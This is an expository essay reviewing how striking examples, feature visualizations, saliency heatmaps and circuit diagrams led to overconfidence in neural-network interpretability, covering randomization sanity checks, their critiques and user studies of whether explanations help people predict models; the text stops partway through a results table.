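# How striking examples and images created premature confidence in AI interpretability

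## What interpretability researchers show, and what it can prove

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Programmers set up a training process that adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs are good, rather than writing its rules themselves. Training does not produce a description of what the weights do, so researchers have to work one out afterwards. They often present their findings through exhibits such as a grid of photographs, a synthetic picture, a diagram of a computation, or odd text from a model they have altered. These exhibits have persuaded many people, but several of the conclusions drawn from them later failed systematic tests.

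### Neurons, activations and features

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. For each input, a neuron outputs one number, its activation. Researchers say a neuron "fires" or "responds" when this number is high. They also use "activation" for the whole list of numbers that a layer outputs.

A feature is a property of the input that a researcher claims the network represents, such as a curve, a floppy ear or the state of Texas. The simplest idea is that each feature has its own neuron. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about an image classifier called InceptionV1, defines a feature more generally as a direction. In a layer of n neurons with activations a₁ to aₙ, a direction is a list of n numbers, v₁ to vₙ, and the strength of the feature on a given input is the sum v₁a₁ + … + vₙaₙ. A single neuron is the special case in which one v is 1 and the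 rest are 0.

The general definition is needed because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues also found a clean car detector in the same network, and the next layer spreads its output over neurons that mainly detect dogs. They suspect this saves room. A layer of n neurons has only n mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones, so the network can fit in extra features as long as those that share neurons, such as cars and dogs, rarely appear together.

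### What "represents" means

In machine learning, people call almost any internal activation a "representation", which commits them to very little, but using representations to explain a model's behaviour requires a stricter definition. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives an invented example in which the language model BERT wrongly marks the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that the model misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation only makes sense if something inside BERT stands for parts of speech and can be wrong about them. Harding sets three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property: the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to do its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. *Representation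 in large language models* (2025) leaves out the third condition, on the grounds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort the meanings of "represent" across neuroscience, computer science and philosophy into levels. At the loosest level, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A stricter usage requires that the information be relevant to the system's goals, or that it be in a form that later stages could readily use. The signal leaving the retina fails the second requirement for object identity, because it contains that information but no simple linear readout can recover it. The strictest usage requires that the state affect what the system does. Baker and colleagues do not rank these usages, since each suits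 some kind of research. But the range of meanings can mislead readers of interpretability research, who may take "represents" in the strictest sense when the researcher has evidence only for the loosest.

The part of a network that represents something doesn't have to be a neuron, so a picture of one neuron may show the wrong object. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, allows for something as abstract as a set of points in the space of a group of neurons' possible activations.

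### Four kinds of exhibit

Top-activating examples are the easiest to make. A researcher runs a large dataset through the network, records one neuron's activation on every item, and shows the few items with the highest activations. For certain neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, the top photographs reliably contain a curve at one angle. Olah and colleagues call these neurons curve detectors.

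A feature visualization is a synthetic image that a researcher makes by starting from noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to raise a neuron's activation. For one InceptionV1 neuron, the result is a jumble of dog heads, recognizable despite their impossible geometry. On its own, the procedure tends to produce meaningless high-frequency patterns, so researchers add constraints that pull the image towards natural photographs. Part of what looks familiar in the image therefore comes from the constraints. Offert (2017) points out in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* that these constraints are already a layer of interpretation.

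A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that, according to the researcher, work together to carry out a particular task. The language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a circuit diagram, in which arrows run from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, and from "Texas" and "capital" features to "say Austin". The diagram condenses an attribution graph, a much larger map of estimated influence between features on a single prompt. The graph describes a more interpretable model that the researchers trained to imitate Claude 3.5 Haiku.

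The remaining kind is a demonstration. Researchers can change a model's activations while it runs, which is called steering, or make a lasting change to its weights, which is called model editing. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and switched on "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

### From the exhibit to the claim

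People who see one of these exhibits tend to conclude that it is typical of how the part behaves, that the part responds to this and little else, and that the network uses the part in this way. An exhibit alone establishes none of these conclusions, and each needs different evidence.

The nine photographs that most activate a neuron, from a dataset of a million, are about the top thousandth of one percent. The neuron's weaker activations are far more numerous and may occur on quite different content. To show that the nine are typical, a researcher has to sample from the whole range of activation, or use the proposed description to predict the neuron's activation on new inputs. Olah and colleagues checked weaker activations of their curve detectors and found that images producing moderate activation contained less perfect curves, or curves at slightly the wrong angle, as expected of a real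 curve detector. For diagrams, readers also need to know how many attempts were made for each one shown. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes and "undoubtedly a biased sample".

It is harder to show that a neuron responds to little besides the named property, because this requires looking for inputs the exhibit leaves out. A row of cat faces would accurately show some of what activates the cat-and-car neuron, but it would be very misleading because it omits the cars. Even when every strong example contains the named property, the neuron may be responding to a correlated one. Baker and colleagues make this point about cells in the visual cortex that neuroscientists call edge detectors. The activity of such a cell correlates with an edge in the image, with the boundary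 of an object and with a scrap of texture, and only inputs that contain one of these without the others can separate them. Olah and colleagues drew artificial images to test the curve detectors and found that straight lines and sharp corners did not activate them strongly, though they concede that some rare second trigger could exist.

To show that a model uses a piece of information, the researcher has to intervene on the model. One common method is activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple case in which the researcher copies activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" and checks whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. If patching a part of the model changes the answer, that part matters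 to the difference between the prompts. The test doesn't detect parts that handle only what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

An intervention also proves less than people often take from it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, work through the example of a chatbot that refuses harmful requests:

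- If activations in some layer predict refusal, then refusal is decodable from that layer. The layer need not play any part in producing it.
- If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, then intervening there affects refusal under the conditions of the test. Other routes to refusal may exist, and the effect may vanish on new kinds of prompt.
- To say of one harmful answer that a particular change would have turned it into a refusal is a counterfactual claim about that single run, and it does not carry over to other inputs without a model of how the parts interact.

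The same reasoning applies to the Sacramento demonstration, which shows that the injected features can control the answer. The further claim that the model normally reaches the answer through "Texas" rests on additional experiments. In one, suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged.

Joshi and colleagues used language models to grade 185 claims from 50 interpretability papers, comparing the strength of each claim's wording with the kind of evidence behind it. For 53.5 percent of the claims, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supports. Excusing conventional phrases such as "the circuit" lowers the share to 47 percent. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest rate. The models agreed with one another only moderately. A hedge such as "may encode" did not lower a claim's grade, so the figure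 measures what a hasty reader could conclude. Joshi and colleagues say it is not evidence against the findings themselves.

The research on curve detectors gives fuller support for a claim about what neurons detect. Besides collecting the exhibits and the artificial images, Olah and colleagues rotated photographs and found that as one detector stopped responding, its neighbor started. They worked out a plausible procedure for finding curves from the weights, and they checked that later neurons that use the detectors' output respond to shapes with curves, such as circles and spirals. Finally, they built their own curve detectors by setting weights by hand. *Curve Circuits* (2021) compares such neurons with the originals and reports that they behave similarly across a range of sizes and angles. With all this evidence, the researchers are unlikely to be badly wrong about what the neurons detect,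 but the work is slow, and few neurons have been studied this thoroughly.

### The "seductive allure of visualization"

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), a position paper from Facebook AI Research, makes a general argument against relying on striking examples and images. Leavitt and Morcos think the main obstacle is that researchers seldom state a hypothesis that a result could refute. They also cite the "abundance and seductive allure of visualization", the habit of adopting methods without checking the principles behind them, too little measurement, and too few controlled experiments on whether explanations help their intended users.

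One argument is that a vivid graphic gives viewers a strong feeling of understanding a network, whether or not it depicts the network faithfully. If that is right, the feeling is almost no evidence that the graphic is faithful, since viewers would have it either way. Looking at more pictures does not help much, because inspection by eye invites cherry-picking, deliberate or not, and researchers can read their own expectations into an ambiguous image.

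Leavitt and Morcos borrow an example from Ferenc Huszár in which the image that activates a neuron most is misleading, even when it is found correctly. Suppose a neuron detects Gaussian noise, like the static on an untuned television, and its activation rises with the probability density of the image. The density is highest at the center of the distribution, which is a uniform gray square. Yet in d dimensions, nearly all samples lie about √d standard deviations from the center. For a color image 224 pixels on a side, d is about 150,000 and √d about 388, and hardly any sample is more than a few standard deviations nearer or farther. A feature visualization of this neuron would therefore show a gray square, which looks nothing like the noise the neuron detects.

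They support the argument with two case studies. The first is about saliency maps, which are heatmaps meant to show which parts of an input mattered. Adebayo and colleagues had found that many of these maps barely changed when they randomized the network's weights. The second is about neurons that respond strongly to one class of image. Morcos and others had switched such neurons off one at a time and found them no more important to accuracy than neurons with no obvious meaning. Leavitt and Morcos then trained networks with a penalty on this selectivity, and performance held steady or improved. However, another group found a mild benefit from selectivity when it removed many neurons together. In language models, removing neurons selective for linguistic properties did more damage than removing less selective ones, although removing a well-known "sentiment neuron" made little difference.

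Leavitt and Morcos advise that "one's skepticism should be proportional to the feeling of intuitiveness". A better reading of this advice is that intuitiveness should not count as evidence for a result. Taken literally, it goes too far, since it would count clarity against a true result, and Leavitt and Morcos themselves prefer an intuitive method to an unintuitive one when all else is equal. They use a series of hypotheses to show what should count as evidence. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how networks function cannot be tested. "We should find feature-selective neurons" can be, but finding some proves little. Their strong version predicts that removing neurons selective for curves will reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to the neurons' selectivity. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that removing a direction spread across many neurons might reduce accuracy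 more.

The paper's case studies show that appealing methods failed, but it includes no experiment on whether people believed in those methods because they were appealing.

Later critics have been harsher. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, write that new findings have regularly caused excitement and that "none have stood the test of time". That claim is much too sweeping if it includes the curve detectors. Hendrycks also helped develop a competing approach that the article recommends.

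### The case for exhibits

Exhibits suggest hypotheses with little effort, including some that no one would otherwise have thought of. Olah and colleagues found neurons in InceptionV1 that they could not explain at first. The neurons turned out to respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, a pattern that helps detect the edge of an object against a blurred background. A researcher who tested only features from a prepared list would have missed them.

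Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, defend this way of working on principle. They argue that a young field does not yet know which hypotheses to compare, just as a physicist in the 1800s could not have listed nuclear fusion as a possible explanation for the Sun's heat. Summary statistics can also be misleading. In one of their own projects, a change to the training method looked promising on these statistics, and they discovered the mistake only when they inspected individual features. They also think some observations need no statistics, because the structure in them is too intricate to be noise or an artifact of the instrument. For example, Robert Hooke's drawings of cells under a microscope would still have shown something real if he had first looked at hundreds of dull specimens and left them out.

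This is a good argument that a pattern exists, and Olah and Jermyn acknowledge its limits. They note that saliency maps can fail their test because much of the maps' structure comes from the input image, and they say it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative work. But the argument does not support the three inferences. Hooke's drawings could show that cork has compartments but not what the compartments do, and naming a neuron is a claim about what it does.

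The two sides disagree less than they seem to about what to do next. Leavitt and Morcos call intuition "an indispensable first step". Sharkey and colleagues, whose review has about thirty authors from many of the field's main groups, treat every description of part of a network as a hypothesis until someone has tested it. They concede that confusing hypotheses with conclusions "has regrettably been commonplace". Lindsey and colleagues defend selected case studies as the best way to judge a method's value, but they still fixed their feature labels and groupings before measuring the effects of their interventions.

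## Heatmaps that looked right on untrained networks

For several years, much of the case for saliency maps was that these heatmaps looked right. Leavitt and Morcos argue against them by citing the experiments with random weights in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018).

### How researchers compute the maps

An image classifier outputs a score for each class, such as "dog". Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, begin with the easiest case, a classifier that multiplies every pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The larger a pixel's weight, the more it matters. In a deep network, the score S_c(I) for class c is a complicated function of the image I, but near any one image I₀ a linear function approximates it:

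S_c(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

The list w is the gradient. It gives, for each color channel of each pixel, how fast the score changes as that value changes. The saliency of the pixel in row i and column j is the largest absolute value among its channels:

M_ij = max over channels k of |w_ijk|

A pixel is therefore bright if changing it slightly would change the score a lot. This is a narrower claim than saying the network used the pixel.

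Plain gradient maps tend to be grainy, and researchers soon looked for cleaner ones. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which changes how the gradient is calculated backwards from the output to the pixels. Many networks contain units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Guided backpropagation also sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU. The resulting picture is crisp, but it is no longer the gradient of the score.

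Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, does not go back to the pixels at all. It stops at the last convolutional layer, whose outputs form small grids that keep the layout of the image. Each grid Aᵏ records where one learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the Z cells of a grid to get that grid's weight, adds up the weighted grids and drops negative values:

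α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂S_c/∂Aᵏ_ij

L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k Aᵏ)

In two common networks the grid is only 14 cells on a side, so the map is blurry. Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied it by the guided backpropagation map to restore fine detail, and called the result Guided Grad-CAM.

Other methods multiply the gradient by the input. Integrated Gradients does this after averaging the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image.

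### Why the maps convinced people

The maps tended to outline the object that a person would point to. Simonyan and colleagues expected this and used their maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition. Their network, which had learned only from class labels, had an error rate of 46.4 percent. The system they had entered a year earlier had learned from boxes and had a higher error rate, 50.0 percent, though the 2013 winner's rate was 29.9 percent. So the maps contained information about where objects were.

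Selvaraju and colleagues also tested whether people could tell which object a map depicted. They took photographs containing two kinds of object, made a map for one of them, and asked 43 online workers to identify it. The workers were right 61.23 percent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44 percent with guided backpropagation, which is no better than the roughly 50 percent expected from guessing. In the paper's example of a cat and a dog, the guided backpropagation maps for the two animals are almost identical, so neither can explain why the network would choose one animal over the other.

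Grad-CAM also had a practical success. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and the Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. This suggested that the network was relying on gender, since 78 percent of the doctors in the training pictures were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. They tested this hypothesis by retraining the network on pictures balanced by gender, and accuracy on a fairer test set rose from 82 to 90 percent.

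The fact that a heatmap highlights what a person would point to is generally weak evidence that it shows what the network used. For example, a network may recognize a boat by the water around it. A method that outlines the main object in any photograph would then highlight the boat, giving a convincing but wrong explanation.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that if a map explains what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. They tested this by destroying the learning in two ways.

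In the first test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones. For Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, they did this in 17 steps, from the output layer back to the input, and made a new map after each step. They also randomized single layers while leaving the others intact, and repeated the tests on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits or items of clothing.

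In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. It reached more than 95 percent accuracy on those images by memorizing them, but it could only guess on new ones. A map that explains how images relate to their labels should look quite different for this network than for one trained on the correct labels.

They measured similarity in four ways. Two were rank correlations, which compare the order of the pixels from least to most important. One kept the sign of each pixel's value, which separates evidence for a class from evidence against it, and the other ignored the sign. The other two measures, the structural similarity index (SSIM) and a correlation between histograms of local edge directions, compare visual structure. As a calibration, they compared real maps with random noise, and all four measures were within 0.005 of zero.

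| Method | After randomizing the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes substantially | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes and breaks into separate patches |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | Still looks similar; the signs become unrelated | Signs change, but the object's shape remains |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Changes, but still marks most of the digit |

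Guided Grad-CAM failed along with guided backpropagation. The methods that multiply by the input had mixed results. The rank correlation that kept the signs of the heatmap values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the other three measures stayed high and a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph. The 2023 review *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* counts only two of the tested methods as fully passing.

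Adebayo and colleagues examined a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. They made guided backpropagation maps for the trained network and for a copy with completely random weights, and the maps were virtually indistinguishable.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also ran an edge detector, a classical image-processing program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no neural network, on the same kind of photographs. Its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants, the methods whose maps barely changed under randomization.

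### Why outlines survive

Adebayo and colleagues work through a tiny network by hand. It slides one random 3-by-3 filter over a gray-scale image, puts each result through a ReLU and adds everything up. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel (i, j) is

Σ_k Σ_l a_(i+k, j+l) · w_kl, with k and l each running over −1, 0 and 1

The nine w's are the filter's weights, and each a is 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 where it is not. In an area of even brightness, the pattern of ones and zeros is the same around every pixel, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern changes, and so does the gradient. The map therefore shows an outline even though the filter has learned nothing. The paper suggests, but does not prove, that something similar happens in deep networks.

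Methods that multiply by the input produce heatmaps that resemble the image because the image is one of the two factors. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the gradient with random numbers and found that the structure of the input still dominated. The effect is strongest for handwritten digits, where the background is zero and so the product is zero everywhere outside the digit. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) concludes from a mathematical analysis that guided backpropagation partially reconstructs the image, in a way "unrelated to the network decisions".

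Edges mark where objects begin and end, so a heatmap that traces the edges in a photograph of a bird looks like a drawing of the bird. A viewer who knows that the network classified the photograph as a bird can easily mistake that drawing for the network's reason. Adebayo and colleagues call this a risk of confirmation bias, but they didn't study viewers, so this part of the explanation is plausible but not shown by their work.

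### Objections to the randomization test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images distorted the results. A random network may respond to a handwritten digit because the picture contains nothing else. Accurate maps of the random and trained networks would then look alike, and the similarity would not be evidence against the method.

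Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which accurate heatmaps should differ between trained and random networks. In one, each image joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso when the network was trained, but both photographs when it was random. The plain gradient did the same, so both methods passed. Yona and Greenfeld tried only these two methods and judged the maps by eye, but their examples count against the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the weights altogether.

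Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticize the measurements. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_AB is the covariance between patches of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a small constant. Pure noise has zero covariance with everything, so a method that outputs noise gets nearly the best possible score. The gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which partly explains why the plain gradient does so well.

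Their other objection is that randomizing a network's upper layers changes it less than it seems to. The lower layers still respond strongly to some regions, and those regions will probably dominate the output whatever the upper weights are. Suppose two groups contain the same number of activations, and every activation in one is at least ten times as large as any in the other. By their theorem, the chance that the weaker group contributes more after randomization is at most about 3 percent. Some networks also have connections that skip layers, so randomizing a skipped layer can leave the output mostly unchanged, in which case a faithful map should also change little.

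They also blurred the regions each method marked as most important in 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured how the trained network's output changed. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients at finding regions that mattered, which is the strongest evidence in its favor. However, the comparison didn't include an edge detector, which might also do well because blurring the main object's outlines will often lower the network's score.

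These replies weaken the verdicts on particular methods. Guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned, and Integrated Gradients passes the test if one keeps the signs of its values. The scores should not be used to rank methods, and Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to detect whether randomization has any effect. Their argument about intact lower layers does not cover the cases in which Adebayo and colleagues randomized every layer and guided backpropagation still produced the same picture. A viewer therefore cannot tell from a guided backpropagation map of an ordinary photograph whether the network has learned anything. Neither group of critics disputes that an explanation should depend on the model, or defends judging maps by how they look.

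### Whether heatmaps help people predict a network

A heatmap can depend on the network's weights and still be useless. One test of its usefulness is whether people predict the network's behavior better with the heatmap than without it.

Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, tested whether people could predict the behavior of a model that answers questions about photographs. Each online worker saw one question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", with 100 images, 50 for practice and 50 for the test. Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly, while others predicted its exact answer from a list of 1,000.

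Feedback during practice raised accuracy at predicting success or failure from 62.66 percent to about 76 percent, and at predicting the exact answer from 21.27 to 51.11 percent. Adding heatmaps, including Grad-CAM, or a chart of the model's confidence brought no significant further gain, and some groups did slightly worse. The researchers had tried the tasks themselves and found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations. Each condition had only two people per question, so the study could have missed a small benefit. A later version, *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018), also tested explanations without feedback and again found no significant benefit.

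The 2018 paper also suggests that the maps held some information about when the model would fail. A small neural network that predicted the model's failures from the question and the Grad-CAM map was right 73.14 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for one that used the question and ordinary image features. These networks learned from tens of thousands of examples, while the workers had fifty.

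Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a small benefit from heatmaps. They asked 64 people with technical backgrounds whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 images. For every image, participants first saw 12 similar examples with the network's results. Half the participants also saw heatmaps of the examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation. Those with heatmaps predicted 60.7 percent of the results correctly and those without predicted 55.1 percent (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one image in 14. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 images. Participants did not know this, but answering "yes" every time would have scored 71 percent.

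The heatmaps had a much larger effect on what participants talked about. Features that a heatmap can highlight, such as ears and legs, made up 83.9 percent of the features participants named when they had heatmaps and 54.6 percent when they did not. Participants with heatmaps less often mentioned background and color, which may also influence a network. Across all groups, people were worse than chance at predicting the network's mistakes.

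*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) compared explanations with a placebo made from random numbers. The study bears on saliency maps only indirectly, because its explanations were bar charts and the task was to pick the more accurate of two models that predict Airbnb prices. Each of the 796 participants saw charts from one of four sources. Participants chose correctly 54.8 percent of the time with the random charts, 50.9 and 54.2 percent with charts of two simple models' own weights, and 61.6 percent with SHAP, a popular attribution method. With one version of the data, participants who saw random charts reached 60.2 percent, possibly because they used the prediction errors on the same screen. Without the placebo, a score like that could have been mistaken for evidence that an explanation works.

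Some methods also have theoretical limits. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that for model classes as flexible as neural networks, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The proof doesn't show that they always fail. The paper adds that running the model repeatedly on well-chosen inputs can work better, which is consistent with the large effect of plain feedback on Chandrasekaran's workers.

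### Testing saliency maps in 2026

Researchers who propose new saliency methods now often run the randomization test themselves. The maps in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) can look like the output of an edge detector, so the paper randomized all the weights and made new maps for 100 photographs. Their correlation with the originals was 0.278, and the highlighted regions hardly overlapped. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) found that the maps of one method, SplitLRP, were almost unchanged after a network's last three layers were randomized. The paper treats the randomization test as one diagnostic among several, because randomizing a network starting with the last layers has known problems.

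The result of a randomization test can depend on how similarity is measured. For one kind of map in *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the cosine similarity between the maps before and after randomization was 0.963, which would suggest failure. But the most important tenth of the image overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is unreliable here because smooth maps without negative values can score high whatever they highlight. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats randomization tests as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be uninformative for the task.

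Recent user studies often measure something other than prediction. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether maps gave enough information and whether they trusted the classification. The 200 participants in *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) guessed which object a heatmap was about, much like the workers in the Grad-CAM study ten years earlier. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), participants marked the parts of a painting they considered relevant to a label such as "Virgin Mary", then ranked seven heatmaps by how well each matched their marks. A heatmap can rank first even if the model relied on a different part of the painting.

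## Synthetic images of what a neuron "sees"

A saliency map applies to one photograph. Researchers make a feature visualization without starting from any photograph, and intend it to show whatever a neuron responds to in general. These pictures did much to spread the idea that single neurons have meanings. Researchers only began testing in 2020 whether the pictures help people predict what the neurons do.

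### How researchers make the images

The method uses the same kind of gradient as a saliency map, but for a neuron's activation a instead of a class score. Starting from an image x of random noise, a researcher changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises a, and repeats this step many times:

x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

The number η is the step size. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) used 2,560 steps for most of its images. An image network applies the same weights at every position, so it has a copy of each neuron at every position. Researchers usually maximize the activations of all the copies together and treat the set, called a channel, as one neuron.

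Without constraints, optimizing an image to activate a neuron produces noise that activates it strongly. *Feature Visualization* compares this noise to an optical illusion and relates it to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Layers that skip or pool pixels seem to contribute to the noise by putting checkerboard patterns into the gradient.

Regularization is the general name for the constraints that researchers add to prevent this. In one common form, they maximize

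a(x) − λR(x)

where R(x) is large for unnatural images and λ sets how much this counts. For example, R can measure the differences between neighboring pixels. That suppresses noise, but it also discourages genuine edges. Another approach is to shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that a pattern builds up only if it still activates the neuron after such changes. The 2017 images went through shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 5 degrees. The strongest regularization relies on a second network that has learned to generate realistic pictures. Researchers search only among that network's outputs, and the results can look almost like photographs.

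### What the regularizer contributes

Some methods use a second network to generate more realistic pictures. *Feature Visualization* points out that a viewer may then be unable to tell which parts of a picture came from the model under study and which came from the generator.

Offert discusses a network, released by Yahoo, that rates how pornographic an image is. Gabriel Goh used a picture generator to find images that the network would rate highest and lowest. The lowest-rated ones showed hills, streams and other pleasant scenery. Goh concluded that Yahoo had probably used such scenes as negative examples in training. Offert concludes that the network had learned a particular human idea of "safe". Both readings are plausible, but a generator can only produce the sorts of things it has learned to produce, so some of the scenery may come from the generator, and the pictures alone are not enough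 to tell.

Weaker regularization can mislead too. For one neuron in InceptionV1, a single optimized image shows eyes and downward curves, which suggests that the neuron detects the tops of dogs' heads. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then optimized several images at once and rewarded them for differing from one another. Some of the new images had no eyes, but all had the texture of fur. Photographs, including one of a spoon that resembled dog fur in color and texture, supported the second reading. However, rewarding difference can also introduce unrelated objects, and the article gives eyes as an example.

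The method's development also involved a selection effect. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) note in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* that researchers refined the procedure to produce the best-looking pictures, mostly on a single network, InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). If researchers keep a change because it makes the pictures easier to read, then the pictures' readability is poor evidence about the network.

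### From DeepDream to an argument about causes

Erhan and colleagues introduced the basic idea behind these synthetic images in 2009, using very little regularization. The images reached a wide public in 2015, when Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka described "simple techniques for peeking inside these networks" on Google's research blog. Their technique, which became known as DeepDream, strengthens whatever a whole layer already responds to. Olah and colleagues recall that a DeepDream image greatly excited people studying the insides of networks.

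The 2017 article came with a picture for every channel in GoogLeNet. Four months later, Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) announced Lucid, a free software library that let anyone make such pictures by opening a notebook and clicking a button. Google advertised Lucid both for explaining networks and for making more artistic DeepDream images.

By 2020 the pictures had become formal evidence. Feature visualization is the first of seven arguments that Olah and colleagues give for curve detectors. They reason that it establishes a causal link because the optimization adds something to the picture only because it raises the neuron's activation, whereas a photograph may contain things that merely tend to accompany whatever activates the neuron. They consider a visualization together with the photographs that activate the neuron most "already quite a strong argument" about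 what the neuron does.

The causal argument is partly right, since the finished picture does activate the neuron. But the regularizer also shapes the picture, independently of the neuron, and the image that activates a neuron most strongly need not resemble what activates it in ordinary use. Leavitt and Morcos give an extreme example, borrowed from Huszár, of a noise detector that responds most strongly to a gray square.

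The inventors of the modern method were more careful than many of its users. They wrote in 2017 that feature visualization by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". They also reported that random mixtures of neurons often produce meaningful-looking pictures, though less often than single neurons do. They labeled their examples of these mixtures as hand-picked. A meaningful picture alone therefore doesn't show that a neuron is a natural unit of the network.

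### Predicting a neuron from its picture

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reported the first controlled test. Participants saw two photographs, one among those that activate an InceptionV1 neuron most and one among those that activate it least, and had to pick the one with the higher activation. To help them choose, they saw nine reference images with very high activation and nine with very low activation, either all synthetic or all photographs.

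The ten participants were right 82 percent of the time with synthetic references. They did little better than the 50 percent expected from guessing when they had no references, so the synthetic images contained useful information. But they were right 92 percent of the time with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, and they were also more confident and answered almost four seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 people, the scores were 72 percent with synthetic images and 91 percent with photographs. When participants saw only one reference image, as readers of a paper often do, the scores fell to 64 percent with synthetic images and 73 percent with photographs.

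People with experience of such networks did no better than lay participants. Scores were only slightly higher for neurons chosen because their pictures were easy to interpret than for neurons chosen at random, and the difference was not statistically significant. Borowski and colleagues conclude that hand-picking is a minor problem here, but with ten participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

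Photographs may have had an unfair advantage because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want explanations of how networks handle natural images. That is a good answer if the goal is prediction, but it does not address the claim that synthetic images are better at isolating causes. A synthetic image can perhaps show whether a neuron responds to the eye or to the whole face, which a row of dog photographs cannot.

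Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that claim directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activates a neuron and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. In one copy the patch lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the neuron more. Someone who knows what causes the activation should be able to see which patch hides it. The researchers recruited 323 people online and assigned 50 to each of five conditions after excluding those who failed attention checks.

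| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% |
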